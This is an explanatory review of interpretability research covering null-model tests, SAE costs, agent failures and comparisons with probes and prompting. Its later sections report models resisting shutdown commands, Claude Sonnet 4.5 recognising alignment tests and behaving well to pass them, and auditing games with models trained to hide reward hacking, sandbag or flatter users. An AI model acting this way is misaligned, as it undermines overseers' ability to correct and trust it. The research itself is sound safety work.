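In a 2009 study, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They deliberately made thousands of comparisons without correcting for the number, so standard analyses found parts of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. Interpretability methods can also find explanations where there is nothing to explain. For example, saliency maps and SAEs give plausible results on random networks.

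Comparing a result with random guessing is often not enough. A probe can beat guessing on an untrained network simply because the input words carry the information. A better comparison is a null model, which lacks the mechanism in question but is otherwise as similar as possible to the real one. The researcher runs the whole method on many null models and calculates

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real score) / (number of null models + 1)

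If 3 of 100 null models match or beat the real score, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 null models, the lowest possible p is 1/21, just under 0.05. The right null model depends on the claim:

| Claim | Null model | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A probe finds a concept | Shuffled labels | Whether the fitting procedure alone produces the score |
| A probe finds something the model computes | The same network with random weights after the word embeddings | Whether the input words already supply the information |
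| A direction controls an answer | Random directions that follow the typical spread of the activations | Whether any ordinary direction would have the same effect |
| A circuit carries out a task | The same circuit search on networks with random weights | Whether the search finds "circuits" in networks that never learned the task |

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tests one kind of direction with both shuffled labels and matched random directions, because passing one test does not guarantee passing the other.

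*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the formula to probes on BERT, an older language model. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomized copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the randomized copies only in the middle layers. Another test used the activations of a small Pythia model to predict the coordinates of places. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and the trained model clearly beat its null models only in the final layers.

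These results mean that a high probe score is weak evidence that the network computed the information itself. BERT may still have information about sentiment, since its advantage over random copies grew in later layers and a test can miss a real difference.

Comparison with a null model would reveal the problem with Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps, because the maps also score perfectly on random networks. But it doesn't help researchers choose between two explanations that both outperform the null model. *The Dead Salmons* therefore recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, for example "either pathway is enough", instead of picking one. It also recommends reporting how poorly even the best explanation fits, and how much the result changes with the random seed, the dataset and the type of intervention. The extra computation can be small, because several of the null models require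 no retraining and at most one extra run of the network. The paper exempts exploratory work meant to suggest hypotheses for later tests.

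## The cost of analysing large models and long tasks

Finding one explanation that fits a model already takes a lot of work, and looking for every such explanation multiplies it. The amount of work depends on the size of the model, the number of features someone has to label, the hours a person needs to understand one prompt, and the length of the behaviour. Money and automation help a good deal with the first three, but much less with length.

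### Model size

An SAE covers only one place in a network, so a complete set needs several for every layer. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of more than 400 SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total. The set covers every layer of the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, but only three of the 46 layers in the 27-billion-parameter model. Training the SAEs took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and Google DeepMind (2024) also put it at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B.

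Storage was a problem too. To train an SAE, the team first ran the model on billions of tokens and saved its activations. At one place in the 9-billion-parameter model, the activation for one token takes about 14 kilobytes, so 8 billion tokens fill about 100 tebibytes. Activations for the whole project filled about 20 pebibytes. The team could have recomputed them whenever it needed them, but estimated that storing them for 10 to 100 days usually cost at most a tenth as much as recomputing them once.

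The next version, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) says building it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over 1 trillion parameters, far more than the models contain.

Cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic used for its attribution graphs, are harder to scale because each feature can write to its own layer and every later one. An 18-layer model has 171 pairs of reading and writing layers, and a 48-layer model has 1,176. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that the number of parameters and the computation therefore grow with the square of the number of layers. The team wrote more efficient code that made the computation grow roughly linearly, but released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. For the larger ones, researchers have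 to use single-layer transcoders. In the team's tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, these needed more features than cross-layer transcoders to account for the same share of the model's output.

A large developer can supply an extra 15% of its training compute, and many questions require analysing only one layer. A university can now analyse small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features per layer, in 17 hours on one machine with eight H100 GPUs.

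### Labels and human hours

Labelling Gemma Scope's 30 million features by hand, at one minute each, would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. Many of the features probably overlap, but even a tenth of that work would be too much for people to do, so language models write most labels.

To explain a model's answer, researchers need to understand its circuits as well as label its features. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reported that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words. Software has since automated some of this work. The pipeline in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) builds a graph, groups its features and extracts a smaller graph in 14 to 24 minutes on one modest GPU. Testing the results took much more computing power. A full set of experiments that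 swapped features between prompts took 17 hours on eight H100s for the largest of four subject areas, and between 0.6 and 1.6 hours for the others.

Prompts also have to be short. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to judge whether a model's code is correct, skipped every prompt longer than 550 characters and kept at most 8,192 features per graph. The model it studied had only 2 billion parameters.

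### Why length is the hardest

An attribution graph explains one output token. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that many other mechanistic studies have the same limit, although some newer methods can handle inputs of varying length. A model working as an agent, for example browsing websites or writing software, may read and write tens of thousands of tokens before anyone sees the result.

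The table assumes that an agent's record is 20,000 tokens long, that Anthropic's "few hours" means three, and that a working year is 2,000 hours. It also assumes that neither method takes longer per graph as the text grows, which is generous to both.

| Tokens to explain | Graphs | Human time at 3 hours each | GPU time at 14 to 24 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 20,000 | 60,000 hours (30 years) | 4,667 to 8,000 hours |
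| Only those the agent wrote, if they make up a quarter | 5,000 | 15,000 hours (7.5 years) | 1,167 to 2,000 hours |
| Fifty important choices | 50 | 150 hours (about a month) | 12 to 20 hours |

The computation is feasible, since a thousand GPUs could produce all 20,000 graphs in a working day. People could probably analyse the fifty choices in the last row, but someone has to know which fifty mattered. An activation verbaliser could help find them because it can describe many positions without building a graph for each, though it may invent details.

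Even with all 20,000 graphs, a researcher would have to connect them. Each graph takes the earlier text as given, including whatever the agent wrote. Suppose an agent buys the wrong ticket at step 40 because of a plan it wrote at step 3. The graph for the purchase might lead back to the words of the plan, but explaining why the agent wrote them requires another graph. Between those steps, the agent read search results and web pages, which came from outside the network and have no circuit to trace. A different plan would also have led the agent to different pages, so the researcher can't change the plan and hold everything after it fixed.

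### A web agent that invents page elements

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) applies the usual interpretability methods to an agent that performs tasks on live websites. The agent runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. At each step, the prompt listed the actions available on the page and told the model to choose one. Asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's site, the agent tried to type into a search box that was not on the list, when it could have clicked "Shop". Of the 2,071 actions collected, 32.6% were not on the list.

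A probe on the last token of the prompt could predict an invented action before the model wrote anything. Its AUC was 0.80, meaning it ranked a random invented case above a random valid one 80% of the time. The team also converted activations in the later layers directly into token scores. In the invented cases, the scores converged on words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore", which suggests that the model had selected a type of button whether or not the page had one.

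Steering with a probe's direction also worked. At the best layer and position, it turned 85% of invented actions into valid ones and 7% of valid actions into invented ones. In 1,000 actions with the same error rate, steering would reduce the invented ones from 326 to about 96. However, a "valid" action only has to be on the list, so it could still be the wrong thing to click. The software already has the list, so it could also use a simple check to reject every invented action and prompt the model again.

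The direction depended on the layout of the prompt. When the team replaced the JSON list with a plain numbered list, the share of invented actions that steering fixed fell from 85% to 58%. If the direction represented only the invention of page elements, the layout should not have made so much difference.

Attempts to find the responsible parts of the network were less successful. The team strengthened attention heads and weakened MLP layers in dozens of combinations, and the best one fixed 8.9% of the invented actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. Strengthening a single MLP layer tenfold did make the agent invent elements, but their names were strings of nonsense instead of plausible names like "Search". This difference is a good reason to doubt that the layer causes the ordinary failure.

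Patching showed that the list of actions mattered, but not why. When the researchers added noise to the list, the probability of "Search" fell to about 0.33, and restoring the normal activations raised it by as much as 0.36. The largest recovery came at the model's last layer, so it reveals little about where the earlier computation took place. Patching also didn't show which property of the list caused the model's error. A researcher can swap the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum in a prompt and see the city change, but a list of page elements has no such obvious part to swap. In half of the valid steps, damaging the list made no difference because the agent had already used the same element and could copy it from its own history.

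The team also tried to create matched pairs by rerunning the agent without the valid action it had chosen. Only 38% of these reruns produced an invented action. By the next step, the original run and the rerun chose the same action only 28% of the time and were often on different pages, so their activations were no longer comparable. A ready-made SAE didn't help either, because the features that best separated invented from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words.

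The study found a warning sign and a partial fix, but did not explain how the model makes the mistake. It covers one fairly small model and one kind of failure. Aghzal and colleagues expect similar obstacles with agents that control robots, use tools or write code, and say that no benchmark yet exists for mechanistic explanations of agents.

### Automating the work

Other models may be able to read the labels and graphs when there are too many for people to read. In the standard procedure that Barez and colleagues describe, one language model proposes a label for a feature, and a second, given only the label, predicts how active the feature will be on new text. The label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. McDougall and colleagues used a simpler test, in which the second model sorted passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't.

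Both tests can give a wrong label a good score. Suppose a feature is active only on passages about Bordeaux wine, but its label is "food and drink". If the test uses ten passages about Bordeaux and ten random ones that happen not to mention food, the label sorts all twenty correctly. But suppose that in ordinary text, 200 of every 10,000 passages are about food and drink, and only one of those is about Bordeaux. A monitor that relied on the label would predict that the feature is active on all 200, and be wrong about 199. Testing the label on harder comparisons, such as passages about other wines, would reveal the mistake.

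A few very large activations can largely determine a correlation score, so a label that fits only the strongest examples can score well even if it is wrong about the weaker ones. A high score also doesn't show that the model learned the feature, since Heap and colleagues got similar scores from networks with random weights.

Tests that use the label inside the model are more demanding. Goodfire ran such a test with activations simulated from AI-written descriptions, and the result is good evidence that automated descriptions can capture much of what a neuron does, at least on the kinds of text Goodfire used. Barez and colleagues cite other systems from 2026 that go beyond single features. Some audit models or intervene on them, and others explain what the parts of a circuit mean instead of only listing them.

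Automation has its own risks. A labelling model can repeat the same mistake across millions of features, whereas a group of people would probably make different mistakes. An AI investigator may also favour the explanation its user seems to want, or report only its successes. If it tests 50 false hypotheses and each has a 5% chance of passing, an average of two or three will pass, and a reader who sees only those will think the evidence is strong.

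Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts check a random sample of the explanations, for example 5%. For Gemma Scope, that would mean checking 1.5 million labels, which would take 12.5 working years at a minute each. Checking a random sample of 1,000 would take about 17 hours and would estimate the overall error rate to within about three percentage points, but it would not find the wrong labels outside the sample. Barez and colleagues also recommend repeating the analysis with different labelling models, checking some of the results by patching, and testing the system on features whose meaning is already known. Even with these checks, they rate automated interpretability as weak against a model that is trying to deceive it.

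Better labels would not be enough for agents, because automation can only label the features that a dictionary contains, and the SAE in the web-agent study had no clear feature for the failure. Aghzal and colleagues suggest training SAEs on records of agents at work, which would require more computing and storage.

### Who can do the analysis

Most of these methods require a model's weights and activations. Orgad and colleagues note that safety concerns about the most powerful models are a common reason for interpretability research, but the companies that own many of those models keep the weights private. For example, outside researchers cannot trace a circuit in Claude as Anthropic can, and can only read what Anthropic publishes about it.

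Anthropic (2025) released software that lets anyone build attribution graphs for popular open models, with a website for exploring them. Gemma Scope had a similar purpose. Lieberum and colleagues noted that much of the earlier work on large SAEs used private models, which made it harder for others to build on. These releases let outsiders test the methods, but not a company's claims about its own model. Results from an open model are a guide to a private one only if the two work in similar ways, and nobody can check that without access to both.

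A company could keep its weights private and still run outsiders' experiments on its own computers. The outsiders would then depend on the company for computing time and for assurance that the model they tested is the one the public uses. They would also need considerable expertise, which Orgad and colleagues describe as a barrier even for people with full access.

Anyone who can chat with a model can ask it to explain itself, without needing its weights or special tools. But Barez and colleagues advise checking these explanations by intervening on the model's internals, which requires access to them.

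## Comparisons with simpler methods

Even a company that has a model's weights and can afford a detailed analysis may not need one. A better prompt, further training or a simple classifier might do the same job for much less.

### When an explanation is useful

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if its insights lead people to do something they would not otherwise have done. The action must serve a goal outside interpretability, such as fixing an error or deciding when to trust a model's answer.

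Orgad and colleagues judge how actionable interpretability research is on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely researchers say what to do. Exact instructions for changing certain weights are concrete, while "This could inform safety research" is vague. Validation is how much evidence shows that the action works. A 2021 paper by Geva and others, which described MLP layers as a kind of memory that matches patterns to stored content, ranks low on both dimensions because it recommended no particular action. Later researchers used the idea to develop ways of editing facts in a model, and that work ranks high on both. Orgad and colleagues therefore don't expect every study to be actionable immediately.

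Testing whether an interpretability method led people to do something they "would not otherwise have done" requires a baseline. Suppose a team uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to discover that a spam filter relies on exclamation marks, and then retrains the filter. If reading twenty of the filter's mistakes would have revealed the same thing, the SAE made no difference to what the team did, even though its finding was correct. Orgad and colleagues say that researchers often compare interpretability methods only with one another, and criticize this as "grading on a curve". They want these methods compared with prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) on ordinary measures such as accuracy.

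Some researchers object to judging the field this way. Orgad and colleagues cite Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points to benefits the field has already produced. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. The discovery of induction heads (attention heads that continue a repeated pattern) later led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. These are good reasons to fund basic research, but they don't help someone choose a tool for a particular task.

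### Detecting a known concept

If SAE entries match the model's own concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should need fewer examples and be harder to mislead than one that uses raw activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and recorded one layer's activation at the last token. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, all trained on the raw activations. The SAE probes used logistic regression on the 16 or 128 entries whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts.

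A researcher who tries many probes and reports the best test score can make any extra method look helpful, because some probes will do well by luck. The team instead simulated a practitioner who picks the probe with the best validation score and only then sees its test score, both with and without SAE probes among the options. Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.87. A practitioner with access to the SAE probe would pick it and get a test AUC of 0.87 instead of 0.89.

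With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The team then made the tasks harder in four ways:

| Difficulty | What the team changed | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples were "yes" | No average improvement |
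| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average improvement |
| Covariate shift | Test texts differed from training texts, for example in language (8 tasks) | Often worse |

For label noise and covariate shift, the validation data would have been misleading, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

A good label for an SAE entry can mislead under covariate shift. In one such failure, the task was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". An entry labeled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

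An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, using each entry's highest strength anywhere in the text instead of its strength at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, the share of tasks on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines still used only the last token. Once the team added a baseline that learned to combine all the tokens, the share fell to 8.7%. Kantamneni and Engels write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when they looked hard for a strong baseline, although they had wanted SAEs to win.

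Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in March 2025 on a more practical task, detecting harmful requests. Some requests came with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's refusals. Other prompts only looked harmful, such as one that asked for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous request. The team trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested the probes on different datasets with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

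They expected probes based on a few SAE entries to do better on the new data, because these should ignore incidental patterns in the training set. But an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 in training and over 0.999 on the new data. No single SAE entry could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 entries did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

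Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations, the probe's AUC fell by less than 0.001 on the training data but by 0.048 on the new data, so a test on familiar prompts would have missed nearly all of this loss.

Smith and colleagues are unsure what the result implies about SAEs in general. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE dictionary could perform worse than a linear probe. The dictionary may also lack the right directions, or represent misleading patterns as clearly as relevant ones. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it does show that a linear probe is the better choice for detecting harmful requests when labelled examples are available. Both methods use the model's activations, so the result favours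 a simple internal method over a complicated one. Smith and colleagues suggest using such probes to monitor the most advanced models with little compute.

Some comparisons have favoured SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which, when labelled data were scarce, removing SAE entries worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) mention work in which SAE-based classifiers seemed better at detecting personal information, though not when all the data were in English. But Kantamneni and colleagues also cite a study in which SAE entries were worse at separating different facts about places than a model's ordinary neurons, a baseline that needs no training.

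### Steering towards a known concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for detecting concepts and for making a model write about them. It uses 500 concepts for each layer tested, taken from the labels of SAE entries for two Gemma 2 models. Each concept has 144 training examples, half of which contain the concept. A language model wrote the examples for less than a cent per concept.

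One of the simplest methods they tested is difference-in-means, which computes a direction from these examples:

w = (average activation on texts with the concept) − (average activation on texts without it)

A researcher detects the concept in an activation h by computing h·w and steers the model by adding αw to h, where α sets the steering strength.

The detection test included texts that used a related word in a different sense. For the concept of a river bank, for instance, such a text might mention a bank that lends money. In the steering test, the model answered everyday instructions, and a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how well it followed the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

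score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The score is zero if any rating is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used the same scoring on their own steered answers, and three of their examples show its effect:

| Concept | Instruction | Steered answer | c, i, f | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | Say "good evening" in French | "Bonsoir", then a warning about drinking | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
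| Poster | Review a symphony concert | A review that keeps mentioning posters | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | Suggest places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama | A guide to Beijing | 2, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

An ordinary average would give the guide to Beijing as high a score as the concert review. With the harmonic mean, a method can't score well just by steering the model so strongly that it writes only about the target concept. Wu and colleagues also chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and calculated the score on the other half.

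Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means at both steering and detection. The best detection methods were all internal ones that learned from the labelled examples. Among the internal methods, only Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 came close to prompting and fine-tuning at steering. It learns a single direction for both detection and steering.

SAEs were at a disadvantage because they had only their existing labels, while the other methods had 144 examples. But someone who already knows the concept can get those examples for less than a cent. Jørgensen and Hansen also think the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That training explains why prompting wins, but it isn't a reason to use another method. A better reason to use one is that users can get around prompts with jailbreaks, as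 Wu and colleagues point out, although none of AxBench's three ratings measures jailbreak resistance.

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that SAEs had done badly because of poor labels. They replaced labels written by a language model with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had added to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They gave each entry the tag that best matched the posts on which it was often active. They then discarded entries that scored low on a measure of influence over the model's output and kept the 50 best matches per forum. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each entry.

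With these entries, SAE steering of Gemma-2-9B scored about as well on several forums as LoRA had in AxBench. (LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights.) Prompting still did better overall, but SAE steering nearly matched it on the concept rating alone, so most of the remaining gap came from answers that followed the instruction less well or were less fluent. When Jørgensen and Hansen picked 100 entries at random and used the entries' old labels, they got roughly the same poor results as Wu and colleagues.

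This is good evidence that AxBench underestimated what well-chosen SAE entries can do, but it doesn't show that they match LoRA. The LoRA score comes from Wu and colleagues' experiment, which used different and often more complicated concepts. Prompting did better with the simpler Stack Exchange tags, and LoRA might have too if Jørgensen and Hansen had tested it on them. Their method did not work well on Llama-3.1-8B. It also needs a labelled dataset, so it loses the main advantage of an SAE, which is that nobody has to choose the concepts in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and see it as more useful for checking what an entry does than for controlling a product.

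Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in the May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, tried another way to pick dictionary features that steer a model. They compared two features that both responded to the word "green" and promoted words for green. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature mostly influenced later features about web colour codes. When they asked for the code for green, suppressing it changed the answer to the code for blue.

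To see whether such connections help in general, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature could steer the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to work. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. It scored 0.457 when it was given only the passages that activate each feature. Adding the words each feature promotes and the later features it influences improved the score to 0.355.

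The usual descriptions were therefore barely better than guessing, and the connections helped a little. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary. With three to five candidates, a researcher could steer with each one and see what happens, so the method would save work only if it could narrow down thousands of them.

### Gemini and the shutdown command

AxBench and the probing studies use tasks with known answers. Safety researchers more often start from a model's strange behaviour and want to know its cause.

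Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, reported that some models sabotage commands to shut them down. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a simulated computer terminal, the model had to request maths problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. On its third request, it was told that the next one would shut the machine down.

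Internal methods would have been expensive on a model of this size, so the team read the model's written reasoning first. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after a warning that it must allow the shutdown, it had written that it needed to finish its task or at least save its progress. This suggested that it did not know which instruction took priority. The team then changed the instructions and ran 1,000 trials of each version:

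| Situation | Gemini complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Told in advance that it must allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Told that the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

The first two figures overstate the model's resistance, since the team counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even looking at a file first. Also, 1,000 trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Still, the experiment tested the explanation by intervening on the suspected cause, and it needed no access to the model's internals. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time when given the clearer instructions.

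The explanation may not apply to every model. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer instructions, they worked less well than Google DeepMind's own, so the exact wording matters. But Nanda and colleagues mention that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted even with Google DeepMind's wording.

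A reader of the post objected that ambiguity was the wrong explanation, and that Gemini had worked out that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal. In the reader's view, clear instructions merely outweighed that reasoning. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut a model might find. Another commenter replied that Gemini only needed to see that a shutdown would interrupt this particular task, which is much less worrying than a general tendency to preserve itself. The experiment does not settle this, and Google DeepMind accepts that Gemini could have a mild preference for staying on. The experiment did show that unclear priorities were enough to produce most of the behaviour, which is useful to anyone who writes instructions for such a model.

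Reading the reasoning worked here because Gemini's written reasoning stated its goal. It would be less reliable with a model like GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning is harder to monitor.

### Claude and the tests it recognised

When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass.

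Anthropic's interpretability team built a steering direction to counteract this. According to Nanda in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, they took the difference between the model's activations when told in a prompt that it was being tested and when told that the user was real. When they subtracted this direction during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

A prompt probably could not have done this. If a model already treats a situation as a test, telling it otherwise is unlikely to change that. More realistic tests might work, but Nanda and colleagues note that Sonnet 4.5 could recognise text written by a language model, which rules out most easy ways of producing them. They could not think of a method they would expect to work better than steering.

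The 8% rate doesn't measure how often Claude misbehaves in ordinary use, because the tests are artificial and the steering only partly removed the model's awareness of them. Steering could also have caused some of the bad behaviour. If the direction contained something related to misalignment as well as to testing, subtracting it could have made the model act worse than it would in a real situation. Nanda and colleagues doubt this happened but think it's important to check. One check would be to steer with unrelated directions of the same size. If that also raised the rate to 8%, the cause would probably be general disruption.

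Despite that uncertainty, the result was actionable in Orgad and colleagues' sense, because it gave Anthropic a reason not to take the 0% at face value. It also required very little interpretability. SAEs did not outperform the simple difference between prompts, although Nanda and colleagues say researchers had worked on SAEs partly hoping to find cleaner directions.

The researchers investigating Gemini could use a prompt because they suspected that the problem was in the instructions. With Claude, the problem was the model's own conclusion, which testers could not reliably change from outside the model. Internal methods are worth trying in cases like Claude's, once someone has checked that better instructions don't help.

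### Searching without a hypothesis

Nanda says that, in his team's experience, SAEs do well when researchers don't know what is going on, but do worse than probes and steering when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. This makes sense because a probe needs labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of something they haven't thought of. Nanda and colleagues credit SAEs with revealing that models have internal representations of whether they can recall facts about a particular person or thing. Researchers have also used SAEs to look for hidden goals.

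Smith and colleagues made an unplanned discovery of this kind in their own data. One of the SAE entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. They noticed that only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by looking at punctuation. They corrected this before training the final probes, so the SAE contributed to the success of the near-perfect linear probe that outperformed it.

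Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, they used an SAE entry for punctuation to discover that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, they used another entry to find sentences with the wrong label. A majority vote of three language models later differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000.

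In both cases, the team found that logistic regression could have revealed the same problem. For the human and AI-written texts, they ran the trained classifier over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation. But they already knew what the problem was, which made it easier to recognise. A fairer comparison would have two teams search the same datasets, one with an SAE and one without, and count the problems each finds. On the sentences with wrong labels, the single SAE entry did classify grammar considerably more accurately than logistic regression, which was trained on those labels.

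An SAE also splits a pattern into separate features, each of which may indicate a different problem, while a single classifier combines them. Searching data this way need not take much compute, because it doesn't require an SAE for the model that will eventually use the data. Smith and colleagues suggest first running the data through a small open model that already has SAEs, such as Gemma 2, before training anything on a larger model.

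## Finding hidden behaviour and ruling it out

An SAE feature that leads someone to a mislabelled dataset is useful even if the SAE misses other features. One clear example that others can check is enough to show that a model has a hidden behaviour. But safety testers often need to show that a model does not have a certain problem, and for that they need a good reason to think that their search would have found the problem if it were there.

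Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found nothing wrong until researchers steered the model away from recognising them as tests. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that steering in random directions did not produce the bad behaviour, so general disruption is unlikely to explain it.

### What a failed search leaves open

Some researchers hope that interpretability can provide this kind of assurance. They argue that a capable deceptive model could behave perfectly whenever anyone was watching, but that faking its internal computation would be much harder. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, says he used to believe this but no longer does. He agrees that behavioural tests are unreliable, but thinks interpretability is unreliable for equally deep reasons.

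One of his premises is that current methods miss features. SAEs, for example, sometimes leave out a rare concept or absorb it into another entry. Another premise is that the explanations researchers do find contain errors. A hidden behaviour could depend on the part of each activation that an SAE fails to reproduce.

Researchers also have no complete list of what a large model computes, so they cannot work out how much of it a method has found. Doctors can estimate how often a test misses a disease by trying it on patients whose disease they have confirmed another way, but interpretability researchers have no such set of confirmed deceptive models.

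A researcher who finds no circuit for deception can't tell whether the model lacks one or the search missed it. Nanda asks whether ruling one out would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model.

One reader objected that understanding 99.9% of a model would be enough, because developers could run only the part they understood and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another replied that no explanation so far had covered more than about 20% to 50% of even the small parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. A further reply was that many rules that make sense individually could still combine to do something unexpected. The objection is sound in principle, but running only the understood part requires a replacement model that works about as well as the original, and the replacements in Anthropic's circuit-tracing work fell far short of that.

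Another commenter thought that developers only need to know whether deception is high and rising from one generation of models to the next, or low and falling, and don't need to rule out every deceptive circuit. This is a much easier question, but the answer is only reliable if the method misses about the same share of deception each time. If newer models are harder to interpret, measured deception could fall while real deception rises.

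Nanda still recommends interpretability, but as one of many imperfect methods used together. This works best if the methods fail in different cases. If two methods each miss 20% of deceptive models and their failures are independent, only 4% escape both. If they miss the same models, 20% still escape.

A mathematical proof could rule a behaviour out, but it would have to cover the whole network. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the example of an image model in which an early neuron that detects curves activates a later one. To guarantee what the later neuron will do, a researcher would also have to prove that no other neuron cancels the signal. Researchers have managed proofs about very small networks. *Compact proofs of model performance via mechanistic interpretability* proves a minimum accuracy for 151 small transformers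 whose only task was to find the largest of several numbers.

### Audits of models with a planted secret

Researchers can create the missing ground truth by training a model to have a hidden behaviour. In an auditing game, one group trains the model this way, and another group investigates it without knowing what the behaviour is.

In March 2025, Marks and others ran such a game with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams discovered this objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only prompt it. The result shows that a thorough audit can succeed, but interpretability deserves only part of the credit, because the training data contained strong clues. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), investigators who could only prompt the models also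 failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent as the investigator, because people can't play the same game twice once they know the answer. The team trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many models then revealed their behaviour when asked, so the team also trained them not to. Half received a weaker form of this training, which showed them good answers to imitate, and half a stronger form, which also penalised revealing the behaviour.

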